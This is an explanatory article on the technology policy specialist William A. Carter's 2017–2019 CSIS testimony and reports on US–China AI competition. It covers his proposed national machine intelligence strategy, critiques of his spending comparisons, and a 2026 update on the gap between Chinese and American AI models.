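# William A. Carter on a US machine intelligence strategy and technology competition with China

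## Who William Carter is and the policy debate he joined

William A. Carter is a technology policy specialist who was deputy director of the Technology Policy Program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington, in the late 2010s. Between 2017 and 2019 he wrote and testified about China's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies, and about how the United States should respond. He wanted the federal government to put much more money and effort into research, education and the adoption of AI at home. He was more sceptical of attempts to restrict Chinese access to American technology, capital and university places, which in his view took up too much of policymakers' attention. One of his reports refers to AI as machine intelligence (MI), a less common term for the same thing.

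### Career

Carter's biography appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019), the official record of a January 2018 hearing at which he testified. He has a degree in economics from New York University. He worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy institute, and at Caxton Associates, a New York hedge fund. Before joining CSIS, he was in the Investment Strategy Group at Goldman Sachs, where he studied how international affairs move markets. His background in economics and finance shows in his approach to AI policy. When a government proposes a restriction, he tends to ask where the money and skilled people will go instead.

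Carter also worked on subjects other than AI. In *The Effect of Encryption on Lawful Access to Communications and Data*, he and his CSIS colleagues Lewis and Zheng looked for ways to balance public safety against privacy as encryption that only the user can unlock becomes easier to obtain. In *Forces Shaping the Cyber Threat Landscape for Financial Institutions*, Carter (2017) covered, among other things, how new defences and mobile banking affect consumer fraud. In 2015 he led an exercise in Singapore on cyber-financial crises for the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum of Southeast Asian states and their partners, according to The Network Forum's *William Carter*.

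Carter also took part in unofficial diplomacy. Lawfare's *William Carter* lists "Track 2" dialogues on cyber and technology policy with China, Russia and Australia. In these dialogues, private experts talk without speaking for their governments. A later biography, OECD.AI's *William Carter*, instead lists "Track 1.5" dialogues, in which officials join the private experts, and adds India and the European Union. CSIS had its own channel to Chinese experts, since James Lewis, Carter's co-author on encryption, leads a long-running Track 2 dialogue with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, according to The National Interest's *James A. Lewis*.

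Carter later moved to Google. By September 2022 he was its global policy lead for responsible AI, AI governance and regulation. Bruegel's *William Carter* lists him under that title as a participant in the think tank's annual meetings. SXSW London's *William Carter* gives a newer post, AI policy lead for Google Knowledge and Information, where he works on the strategy for the company's consumer products. He did all the work on China discussed here while at CSIS.

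William Carter is easy to confuse with Ash Carter, who was Secretary of Defense from 2015 to 2017 and had also advised Goldman Sachs, according to a Department of Defense biography. Ash Carter said in 2016 that humans would always remain involved when the US military used force. William Carter quoted the remark in his 2018 testimony but argued that the Pentagon should not rule out autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time.

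Carter's CSIS work is best read with its funding in mind. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, funded the machine intelligence report, as BigDATAwire's *Call For U.S. Machine Intelligence Plan Stresses Trust* (2018) noted, and supplied several of its authors. *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI* (Carter and Crumpler, 2019) belonged to a series whose backers included Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Semiconductor Industry Association. Chip makers earn a lot of money in China, so they had an interest in the warnings against broad restrictions. That does not make the warnings wrong, and CSIS attributes the views in its publications to their authors.

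### The American reports and the Chinese plans

In late 2016, with only months left in office, the Obama administration published three reports on AI. Foreign Policy's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) summed up their common conclusion that machine learning, in which a system improves from data without explicit programming, would drive change across both the economy and national security. Two of them came out in October. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed policy in general, and Carter took from it his figure of $1.1 billion for federal spending on AI research in 2015. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* covered the research that Washington should fund.

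Carter and Crumpler thought that Beijing had made better use of the two October reports than Washington. They wrote that China's own AI plan drew heavily on the reports' ideas and that China then paid to carry them out, while the American commitment stayed "largely rhetorical". The title of the *Foreign Policy* article shows that this comparison was made before 2019.

China already had several industrial plans by then. In 2014 the central government issued guidelines for the chip industry and set up an investment fund, which had provided more than $20 billion by the time Carter testified. In 2015 it added Internet+, a plan for the digital economy, in March and Made in China 2025 in May. Made in China 2025, the best known abroad, was meant to move Chinese manufacturing from low-cost assembly into high technology. Ministries attached detailed targets to it. A 2016 robotics plan, for example,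 set a goal of 100,000 domestically produced industrial robots by 2020. Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who testified beside Carter in January 2018, traced the effort back three decades to a research programme that Deng Xiaoping had approved.

China's State Council, its cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. It has three dates. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI technology and its use. By 2025 it was to produce leading research, help set the laws and ethics of the field, and bring AI into traditional industries. By 2030 it was to lead the world. Carter and Crumpler sorted the contents into four goals:

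- make China the centre of fundamental AI research and theory;
- lead in applied research and in new products and services;
- build an AI industry that dominates world markets;
- use AI to make older industries more efficient and move them into more valuable kinds of production.

Observers disagreed about how much a plan like this directs anyone. Representative Elise Stefanik, who chaired the January 2018 hearing, described China's national plans as a top-down agenda driven by the government, and Cheng agreed. Carter and Crumpler's interviews in China suggested looser control. Officials at three ministries told them that the AI plan was a signal to private firms about the Communist Party's priorities, since companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had developed outside the state. Much of the public money came from cities, where local party officials competed for promotion by backing AI.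 Chinese officials had reasons to play down state direction to American visitors, and Carter and Crumpler themselves noticed that Beijing said less about its scheme for recruiting scientists from overseas after its industrial ambitions met hostility abroad. But the cities' role and the heavy private investment that preceded the plan are consistent with looser control.

The plan's military implications worried Washington most. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) used Chinese-language documents to describe how Chinese strategists envisioned using AI, and Carter cited her work in his testimony. The State Council's text is milder than some American commentary on it. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, noted that the plan promises international cooperation on AI rules and does not address arms races (CNAS 2019). In 2018, a Chinese government research institute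 went further and urged Beijing to avoid an AI arms race.

China connects its commercial plans to its armed forces through military-civil fusion, a policy of joining commercial and military research so that each serves the other. For instance, military researchers develop products with leading technology companies. Carter told the House subcommittee that the policy imitated American efforts, naming In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, and the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), an office that the Pentagon set up to buy from technology start-ups without its usual slow contracts. Both were tiny compared with ordinary defence procurement. Paul Scharre of CNAS, the third witness, thought that China could move private inventions into its military more easily, and he blamed the Pentagon's difficulties largely on barriers it had created.

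### Three offsets

American defence planners believed they could make up for a rival's military strength by leading in a new generation of technology, an approach called an offset strategy. Carter's written testimony, *Chinese Advances in Emerging Technologies and their Implications for U.S. National Security* (2018), gives the usual history. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. In the 1970s it invested in precision munitions, stealth, and satellites for surveillance and communications, a programme that strategists call the second offset.

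Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the third offset in 2014 (Cohen, 2017, *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia*). It relied on AI and robotics, small devices with connections everywhere, and quantum computing. Carter argued that the earlier offsets had worked because the rival did not know it was in a race and kept spending on forces that were about to matter less. The new difficulty he saw was that China did know, and was investing in the same technologies. He called this China's own "first offset", with the United States now the conventional power that a challenger tries to get around.

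His history is a little too simple, because the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and can hardly have missed the nuclear race. But the point about the third offset does not depend on that history. If both sides pursue the same technologies, and private companies develop most of them in the open, neither side can count on surprising the other.

By the end of 2017 this worry was common in Washington. Eric Schmidt, then head of Google's parent company, called for a national AI strategy that November. Clark (2017) reported in *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* that Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary and the main author of the third offset, agreed with Schmidt that the country had no coherent strategy.

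### What CFIUS and export controls can reach

While a national strategy remained an idea, Congress already had two ways of holding technology back, and it was preparing to extend both.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks. At the hearing, Cheng described it as a gatekeeper that looks at foreign purchases of existing companies. An investor could get around it, and Cheng gave the hypothetical example of a venture capital fund with a Delaware address and Chinese money, which would look like any other American fund. Representative Rick Larsen recalled that when Congress last rewrote the committee's rules, the concern was Middle Eastern companies buying ports, and nobody was thinking about minority stakes in software start-ups.

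Export controls require companies to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides on licences for commercial technology and keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. The bureau can still approve these exports, so the harm a licence requirement does depends on how freely the bureau grants licences, as Carter and Crumpler's *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition* (2019) explains.

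Both instruments work best on plainly military technology. They are harder to apply to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Carter told Congress that virtually every technological breakthrough in the digital age is dual-use. He deliberately chose ordinary examples: fitness trackers, small drones, Google Maps, and the song-recognition app Shazam.

Carter said the military value of AI comes from combining many technologies that look harmless separately, so CFIUS, which judges one deal at a time, could approve every purchase and still miss the danger. Data raises a similar problem. The government had just blocked an acquisition by Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, and Carter argued from the case that reviewers should consider "enabling commodities", which are not threats in themselves but could help China create one.

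Scharre suggested that the executive branch draw up a list of critical technologies for use in investment reviews and update it regularly. Cheng objected that officials have every reason to add items and none to remove them, a problem already seen with export controls. Carter agreed with Cheng. He said that AI was more like the computer than like stealth technology, and that a list broad enough to cover what mattered for security would also cover much of the civilian economy.

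All three witnesses wanted change. Carter supported a bill to extend CFIUS reviews to joint ventures and to investments that stop short of control, even though he had argued a few weeks earlier, in *The Plan to Build the Jobs of the Future Is Losing Us the AI Race* (2017), that restricting Chinese investment would push China towards cyber theft. The two positions are compatible if the reviews stay selective. Segal (2017) took a similar middle view before another House committee, arguing that reform of CFIUS and export controls was necessary but not sufficient, and that Congress had to block transfers of critical technology without harming the United States. In 2018 Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act and the Export Control Reform Act, which tightened investment screening and export licensing for "emerging and foundational technologies", including AI.

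### Four documents

Carter set out his position over these two years mainly in four texts.

- **9 January 2018.** *Chinese Advances in Emerging Technologies and their Implications for U.S. National Security* is his written testimony to the House Armed Services Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. It compares Chinese and American technology and proposes a response.
- **1 March 2018.** CSIS launched *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States* (2018) at a public event where an Nvidia executive was among the speakers. Carter's co-authors were Crumpler, Kinnucan and colleagues, all but Crumpler from Booz Allen Hamilton. It is his fullest account of what to build at home.
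- **September 2019.** *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI*, with William Crumpler, then a research assistant at CSIS, measures China against the four goals of its plan. The authors drew on public data and on four trips to China over 18 months.
- **October 2019.** *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, also with Crumpler, is a short commentary in question-and-answer form. They wrote it after the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations, eight of them technology companies, to the Entity List over abuses against Uighur Muslims in Xinjiang.

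## How strong Carter judged China's technology to be

At the hearing on 9 January 2018, members of the House Armed Services subcommittee asked more than once whether China had already caught up with the United States, and they got three different answers. Dean Cheng said that China was increasingly developing technology as fast as the United States or faster, and pointed out that the world's two fastest supercomputers were both Chinese. Paul Scharre ranked China second to the United States in AI. William Carter described the AI competition as neck and neck and thought China might be ahead in quantum technology, though his most urgent warning did not depend on which country was ahead.

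### Disabling American forces

In his written testimony, Carter divided the technologies in China's offset strategy into two groups. The first consists of cyber attacks, anti-satellite weapons and electronic jamming, which disrupt American forces. The second, mainly AI and quantum technology, would determine the long-run balance of economic and military power.

The disruptive group matters because American forces depend on data. Carter accepted that the United States had more and better ships, tanks and missiles than China, but many of them work badly or not at all without satellites and networks. Chinese military thinkers, he wrote, sum up this weakness as "No satellites, no fight." China had tested anti-satellite missiles and directed-energy weapons, ways to jam or fake satellite signals, and satellites built to attack other satellites. In 2015 it combined its cyber, space and electronic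 warfare units into the Strategic Support Force.

Carter explained how this could lead to war. Chinese strategists expect a cyber attack to work best at the very start of a conflict, before the victim is alert and has fixed its weaknesses. The Chinese military therefore probes American networks for weaknesses in peacetime, with no single intrusion serious enough to provoke retaliation. If it became confident that it could cripple American forces for long enough to gain the upper hand, it would have a reason to strike first. Its technology would only have to be good enough to make American systems useless, even if it did not match American technology, so Carter thought that parity was often the wrong thing to measure.

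His remedy was resilience, meaning that American forces should be able to keep fighting after losing satellites and networks, so that China never gains that confidence. He gave practical examples:

- train troops to operate "in analog mode", without data links;
- buy only weapons that keep some basic function when satellites fail;
- replace a few very capable government satellites with many small, cheap ones, and add backups on the ground;
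- secure the supply of chips for weapons and find better ways to test them.

Representative Austin Scott asked whether the Pentagon was becoming more dependent on satellites. Carter agreed that it was. He said that systems that rely on satellites perform impressively and that nobody was threatening American satellites in the wars the country was then fighting.

Carter's evidence here is mostly from tests, and hitting one satellite does not prove that China could disable enough of them at once. China's own forces also become vulnerable to the same kind of attack as they come to rely on satellites. But resilience is useful even if Carter overestimated China because, as he noted, Russia, Iran and North Korea see the same weaknesses.

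### "Neck-and-neck" in AI

Parity matters more for AI, where Carter was worried about who would develop and sell the next generation of technology. He offered fairly little evidence that the two countries were level. China published more AI papers than any other country, but American papers were cited more often, which he took as a sign of greater influence. He also listed fields in which Chinese companies had advanced, such as translation, image analysis and autonomous driving. Scharre noted that the 2017 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading research conference, accepted roughly as many papers from China as from the United States. This is stronger evidence than Carter's, because reviewers select conference papers, so acceptances reflect quality better than total output does.

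Some of Carter's other answers that afternoon pointed to an American lead. When Representative Jackie Speier asked whether China had eclipsed the United States in genetics, he replied that in synthetic biology, AI and quantum technology, a small elite matters much more than the number of researchers. He thought the best people in many of these fields were still at American institutions. He also told Representative Jim Langevin that American investors were making better choices than Chinese ones. Given these remarks, "neck-and-neck" looks more like a warning about the trend than a measurement.

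### Data and quantum technology

Carter argued that American companies had a head start in gathering data from outside China. This mattered because machine learning depends on data, and China's population looked like a decisive advantage. His testimony repeated an estimate from Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* that China would have 20% of the world's data by 2020 and 30% by 2030, leaving 70% elsewhere. He said that Facebook alone had more than 2 billion users around the world, compared with China's population of 1.4 billion, and that Chinese companies knew almost nothing about anyone outside China.

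Kania later became more cautious about such figures. In *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) called estimates like the 30% crude. They concluded that neither country had a general advantage in data and that comparisons only made sense for a particular industry or use. This weakens both Carter's reply and the claim he was answering, because a billion shopping records from any country do not help a car recognise a pedestrian. His point about variety holds up better, and Imbrie and colleagues made it too.

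Carter was most impressed by China's quantum technology, which uses very small particles to compute, communicate or take measurements in ways that ordinary electronics cannot. Scharre told the subcommittee that a practical quantum computer could break existing codes, including those protecting messages an adversary recorded years earlier. Carter wrote that China "may already be well ahead". He cited the quantum communications satellite Micius, a fibre link between Beijing and Shanghai, billions of dollars of research, and a radar that China claimed could detect stealth aircraft. He suspected that China had exaggerated some of this, and he admitted that secrecy made the American position hard to judge.

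The satellite and the fibre link are achievements in communications, and they are weak evidence of who will build a useful quantum computer first. When Langevin asked who would, Scharre said that it was difficult to assess from public sources, and Carter talked about American researchers who could not get funding.

### *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI*

Carter had much more evidence by September 2019. For their report, Carter and Crumpler compared public statistics on China with those on the United States and other Western economies. In China, they visited facilities and interviewed engineers, entrepreneurs, investors, officials, academics and reporters. Outside China, they spoke to executives of American platforms that competed with Chinese companies. They did not trust any one kind of source, because Chinese experts tended to exaggerate and foreign competitors to be dismissive. They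 leave many interviewees unnamed, so readers cannot tell how representative they were. The series received money from Microsoft, the two American business associations, the Japan External Trade Organization, the General Electric Foundation and the Smith Richardson Foundation.

Carter and Crumpler called Beijing's method an ecosystem approach. China trains AI specialists, pays for research, builds the infrastructure AI needs and encourages older industries to adopt AI, all at the same time. The infrastructure includes cloud computing and 5G mobile networks. They expected China to spend between $130 billion and $220 billion on 5G from 2020 to 2025.

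They then measured progress towards the four goals of China's AI plan. These are some of their comparisons:

| Goal | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | Papers accepted at the 2018 AAAI conference | 265 | 268 |
| Fundamental research | Highly cited papers in five newer areas of AI, 2016–2018 | 26 | 29 |
| New products | Share of the world's AI patent applications | 37.1% | 24.8% |
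| New products | Patents still in force after five years | 37% | 85.6% |
| World markets | Number of AI companies | Over 1,000 | About twice as many |
| World markets | Foreign share of visitors to the main search engine | Under 7% (Baidu) | 73% (Google) |
| Older industries | Predicted spending on software by organisations, 2018 | $23 billion | $295 billion |
| Older industries | Predicted share of company computing in the public cloud, end of 2020 | 29% | 45% |

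China had overtaken the United States in the quantity of AI research and was catching up in quality. It may have passed the United States in total AI papers as early as 2004. Chinese researchers submitted 30% more papers than Americans to the 2018 AAAI conference but had about the same number accepted, and only four of the 50 universities with the most papers at another leading conference in 2017 were Chinese. In three of the five newer areas, however, Chinese academics published more than American ones in 2018. Carter and Crumpler wrote that even the biggest enthusiasts for Chinese AI accepted that the United States led in fundamental discoveries.

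Chinese companies were better at applying AI than at inventing it. They had some of the world's largest facial recognition deployments, but people at leading firms, including Chinese ones, agreed that American companies generally had better technology. Each Chinese firm praised its own technology, and many privately dismissed their Chinese rivals' claims. Baidu's driverless cars had driven just over a million miles in total by mid-2019, while those of Google's sister company Waymo were driving that far every month in 2018. China bought more industrial robots than any other country, but Chinese manufacturers supplied only about a third of them. Drones were an exception, as the Chinese company DJI led the commercial market.

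China's AI industry had grown quickly, perhaps too quickly. Chinese AI start-ups raised $4.9 billion in 2017, more than American ones for the first time. In the first half of 2018 their funding fell to less than a third of the American total, and more than 90% of the funded start-ups were losing money. Chinese internet companies had also failed to win many users abroad, so they could not collect the data they needed to serve foreign users. Google's voice assistant worked in 30 languages and Apple's in 21, while Chinese assistants were almost entirely limited to Mandarin and other Chinese dialects.

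China was furthest behind in older industries, where Carter and Crumpler expected AI to create most of its value. In one survey of Chinese manufacturers, nearly 90% were still in the early stages of digitisation, so they had few records for an AI system to learn from. The government published little of its data, and officials had falsified some of what it did publish, including growth and pollution figures. The government also banned public maps accurate to better than five metres, which held back the driverless cars it was trying to promote.

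Some of these comparisons are weaker than others. The figure for abandoned patents covers all Chinese patents, not only those for AI. The software figures exaggerate the difference in actual use because Chinese companies often relied on pirated copies, as Carter and Crumpler noted. Still, China's weaknesses appear in so many separate measures that correcting one or two would not change the overall assessment.

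They called China's progress "uneven" because the country did well where a huge home market and permissive rules helped, as in shopping apps, and badly where success depended on original research, foreign customers or orderly company records. Some policies both helped and hurt Chinese companies. Restrictions on sending data abroad and deliberately different technical standards protected Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent from foreign competitors, but also cut them off from foreign data and partners.

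### From "neck-and-neck" to "uneven"

In January 2018, Carter judged the United States and China to be level in AI. Twenty months later, he and Crumpler described the United States as the global leader. They considered China's aim of parity by 2020 ambitious and its aim of leadership by 2030 possible.

China had not fallen back between Carter's testimony and the 2019 report, and on most research measures it had gained. His assessment changed because he used a wider set of measures. In his testimony he counted papers and listed what leading companies had achieved, and on those measures China did look close. The 2019 report also covered foreign sales, patent quality and ordinary factories. His purpose had changed too. He told the subcommittee about China's strength to argue that the United States needed a strategy, whereas in 2019 he was also arguing against panic. Both times he wanted Washington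 to invest more at home, so his advice depended less on the exact size of the gap than his wording suggests.

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thought the gap had already closed. Their 2020 Belfer Center paper, *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, argued that China was already a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and security uses of AI. Chinese people spent $50 through mobile payments for every dollar Americans spent. Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 facial recognition contest. The US-based Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence projected that by 2025 China would lead even in the most-cited 1% of AI papers.

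Allison and Schmidt used much of the same evidence as Carter and Crumpler but interpreted it differently. For example, they wrote that Chinese firms were beating American ones at speech recognition in all languages, and that Baidu had reached human level a year before Microsoft. Carter and Crumpler reported the same milestone but added that Baidu had reached it in Chinese and Microsoft in English, which makes it weak evidence that either was ahead. Allison and Schmidt had better evidence in iFlytek, a Chinese company that regularly beat American teams in English. They also gave most weight to consumer products, where China was strongest.

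Allison and Schmidt were closer to Carter on what would decide the future. They thought China would have the advantage if the next decade was mainly about applying existing methods, and the United States would if the decade brought new breakthroughs. They also expected the United States to keep its lead in quantum computing for a decade, a more favourable view than Carter's in 2018.

### The gap in 2026

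The competition now centres on large language models, general-purpose systems that write text and computer code. Testers can compare these models directly, so patent and paper counts matter less. One common measure is Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. In May 2023 the best American model scored more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese one fewer than 1,000. By March 2026 that gap had nearly closed, according to Fortune's (2026) report on Stanford University's annual AI Index.

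Estimates of the gap in months are easier to interpret. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model the centre had assessed, but about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Two other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, as The Decoder reported. These two estimates are only a rough guide to China's position, although most Chinese labs release their models openly.

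The gap seemed to shrink suddenly in July, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena's text leaderboard. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that Opus 4.8 had been the American company Anthropic's flagship until the month before. The testing firm Artificial Analysis placed only two newer American models ahead of Kimi. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

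Kimi did much worse on harder tasks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave models a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Another test had 41 tasks in which models had to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers called these results preliminary, and they cover only one field. But Chinese models were clearly behind in cyber attack, the Chinese capability that worried Carter most in the short term.

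Reports since July have differed on whether China's AI gap with the US is narrowing or widening. Bloomberg Intelligence put the overall performance gap at a record low of 6% that month, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October the state-owned China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in test scores can take months to make up. A lag of roughly four to eight months fits most of the evidence from 2026.

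People disagree about how Chinese labs stay this close with less computing power. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Analysts quoted by Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, thought that Chinese labs' improved efficiency was also part of the explanation. The explanation matters for forecasts because a lab that learns mainly from its rivals' models will find it hard to overtake them.

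In 2019, Carter and Crumpler expected a lack of foreign data to confine Chinese AI companies to their home market. That weakness has largely gone. Chinese AI now has users all over the world, partly because it is cheap and open, and foreign developers can adapt open models with their own local data. According to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), developers have made more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

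## The national strategy he proposed for machine intelligence

Carter thought the United States should respond to China mainly by investing at home. He explained how in *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States* (2018), which he wrote with Crumpler, Emma Kinnucan, Josh Elliot and Kirsten Lloyd. Elliot was director of machine intelligence and data science at Booz Allen Hamilton, which paid for the report. The company had an interest in its conclusions because more federal spending on machine intelligence (MI) would probably bring it more contracts.

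### Why "machine intelligence"

Elliot said the term "AI" made people think of killer robots and that the authors wanted to calm the debate, according to Defense One's *Needed* (2018). He defined machine intelligence as machines augmenting humans to accomplish a specific task. The report defines it more broadly as performing tasks that normally require human intelligence, as quoted in AIwire's *Report Calls for U.S. AI Strategy Based on Trust* (2018).

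The two definitions differ on whether a person has to be involved. A program that helps an analyst search drone footage fits both, but a weapon that picks its own targets fits only the one in the report. That broader definition is also a common definition of AI, so the term "machine intelligence" changed the tone more than the subject. The report inserts "[MI]" into Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, as an extract in ThePrint's *Artificial intelligence-based warfare is the new space race among nations* shows. By September 2019, Carter and Crumpler were writing "AI" instead.

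### The argument for a strategy

The case for federal action, in the report and in Carter's testimony to Congress two months earlier, has four steps:

- MI will determine which countries have economic and military power.
- Other countries have national strategies for MI, and the American one is out of date.
- Companies will not fund enough long-term research themselves.
- The federal government therefore has to fund research and coordinate a strategy of its own.

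Carter and his co-authors noted that the technology sector directly produced 7.5% of American GDP and provided over 7 million jobs. This shows how much technology in general added to the country's economic power, but it does not separate MI from the rest of the sector. They expected MI to change military power most in command and control, where it could devise new strategies, anticipate an enemy's moves and coordinate many scattered units. In 2018 there was little combat experience to check this forecast against.

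China clearly had a strategy, and Canada, France and Britain had announced their own, which put more emphasis on privacy and fairness. Elliot told Defense One that the Obama administration's research plan of October 2016 had "kind of gone stale". But other countries' plans are a weak reason for the US to write one, and Carter did not want to copy China's. He told Congress that central planning wastes money and distorts markets. He wanted federal agencies to share an understanding of national goals, without an elaborate system to coordinate them. It is hard to see why agencies would act on that understanding if doing so cost them money, a problem Carter encountered in 2019.

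The argument about research is the strongest of the four. Companies have little reason to pay for work that may earn nothing for decades, but the government can wait 20 or 30 years for a result. Carter gave the internet as an example of a success. Companies do, however, fund some speculative AI research. In November 2017 Carter described AutoML, a Google project to build machine learning programs that write other machine learning programs. He thought it was years or decades from widespread use. Public money therefore does the most good where companies are not already spending. Carter accepted this, and wanted the government to support long-term "moonshot" research without duplicating or subsidising what firms were doing anyway.

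Others reached similar conclusions with different arguments. New (2018) argued in *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that investment by leading companies was not enough, because a country also needs skills, data and organisations that are free to use AI. His proposal for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, had 40 recommendations, according to Nextgov's *Think Tank Offers AI Strategy Pointers for White House, Congress* (2018). The proposal included separate AI strategies for particular industries. Carter moved towards this industry-specific approach in 2019, when he and Crumpler asked for financial incentives for older industries to adopt AI.

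### What the government should do

The authors wanted the government to fund risky, long-term research and research for national security. Elliot suggested a consortium of government and industry, with money going through the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, its start-up office DIUx and, for universities, the National Science Foundation.

**Workforce.** The report called for more computer science education and for training in skills such as programming and building AI models. In his testimony, Carter criticised the usual emphasis on STEM because the United States was short of specialists in AI, data science and materials science but had too many graduates in chemistry and biotechnology. He expected automation to reach technical skills first, making critical thinking, empathy and communication more valuable. He therefore wanted a strong group of technical experts and a much larger workforce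 with basic digital skills and a broad education. Language models have since learned to write computer code, which supports his point about technical skills and makes the report's emphasis on programming look dated.

Carter thought federal policy was making the shortage worse. The Trump administration had created a $200 million STEM fund but had also proposed cutting $9 billion from the Department of Education, and a House tax proposal could have raised some graduate students' taxes by as much as 300%. Meanwhile, high industry salaries were drawing away the academics who would train the next generation.

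Carter and his co-authors wanted government agencies to publish more data for training AI models, with privacy protections and common quality standards. They warned that poor governance would erode public trust, citing the censure of Google's DeepMind for mishandling British patients' records. In his testimony, Carter was less sympathetic to privacy rules. He listed the European Union's data protection law among policies that hurt American companies, although he accepted that Washington had to balance legitimate privacy concerns against the need for data.

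On markets, Elliot mentioned lowering barriers for start-ups, while Carter put more weight on legal certainty. Carter argued that companies and customers would hesitate to use AI until they knew the rules on safety, privacy and liability, so good regulation would help the industry grow. He also wanted the Pentagon to make quick purchases from commercial firms routine and to tolerate the mistakes that would follow.

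**Safety standards.** The government would lead in developing standards for safety, ethics and control, and work with companies on testing and certification methods. Certification would show buyers that a system had met the standards. This could help both the public and honest developers, since a hospital cannot easily judge a diagnostic program for itself. The authors wanted this system to grow "in partnership with industry, not in opposition to it". Such a partnership brings in technical knowledge that officials lack, but it also gives companies influence over the tests they will have to pass.

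### Seven billion dollars against one

Carter told Congress that two Chinese cities, Xiangtan and Tianjin, had pledged $7 billion for machine intelligence projects, while the entire US government spent $1.1 billion on AI research and development in 2015. The pledges probably came before China's national AI plan, although he presented them as a response to it. The newer of the two newspaper articles he cited appeared on 20 July 2017, the day China published the plan.

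The larger problem is that a city's pledge is not comparable to a year of federal research spending. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, explained that Chinese governments often support industry through "guidance funds", which are state-backed venture capital funds. A city puts in a small share and hopes that private investors and state companies will supply the rest. By late 2018 such funds had raised at most a third of what they had announced, and most planned to spend it over as long as ten years. If the $7 billion followed that pattern, it would come to about $230 million a year, much of it not from the government and most of it not for research.

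Acharya and Arnold, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also estimated how much China actually spent on AI research and development. They started with the finance ministry's 2018 totals of $9.4 billion for basic research and $53.9 billion for applied research and development. From grant records and calls for proposals, they judged that AI accounted for 1% to 3% of the basic research and 3% to 10% of the applied research and development. They then added a very rough allowance for military research and arrived at a few billion dollars, or at most closer to $10 billion. The US planned to spend on a similar scale in fiscal year 2020, with nearly $1 billion for civilian agencies and about $4 billion for the Pentagon.

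Colvin, Liu and colleagues were even more cautious in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (2020). They thought that comparing a later Tianjin announcement, of a $15 billion fund, with US federal research spending was probably misleading, because the money did not appear to be annual, limited to research, provided by the central government or actually spent. Their objections apply equally to Carter's comparison. They could identify only $138 million of Chinese civilian spending in 2018 that was even partly comparable with the American figures. They called this a lower bound, and the two main programmes they examined accounted for only about a tenth of China's civilian research budget.

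Carter's figures do not show that China was outspending the United States. Acharya and Arnold found that basic research was a small part of China's public spending on AI, which makes China a poor model for what Carter wanted. His argument from companies' incentives still holds, because it would justify public research even if China spent nothing.

In 2019 Carter and Crumpler instead compared the administration's AI investment with the federal budget. They put the investment at $3–5 billion at best, or about 0.1% of the budget, and called it "paltry" for technologies that would support the next generation of economic growth. This comparison avoids the difficulty with Chinese pledges, but it does not show how much more money researchers could use well.

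### "Overblown" warnings

Carter and his co-authors wrote that "the apocalyptic warnings voiced by some in the tech community are overblown", but accepted that machine intelligence would create new problems of privacy, bias, safety and control.

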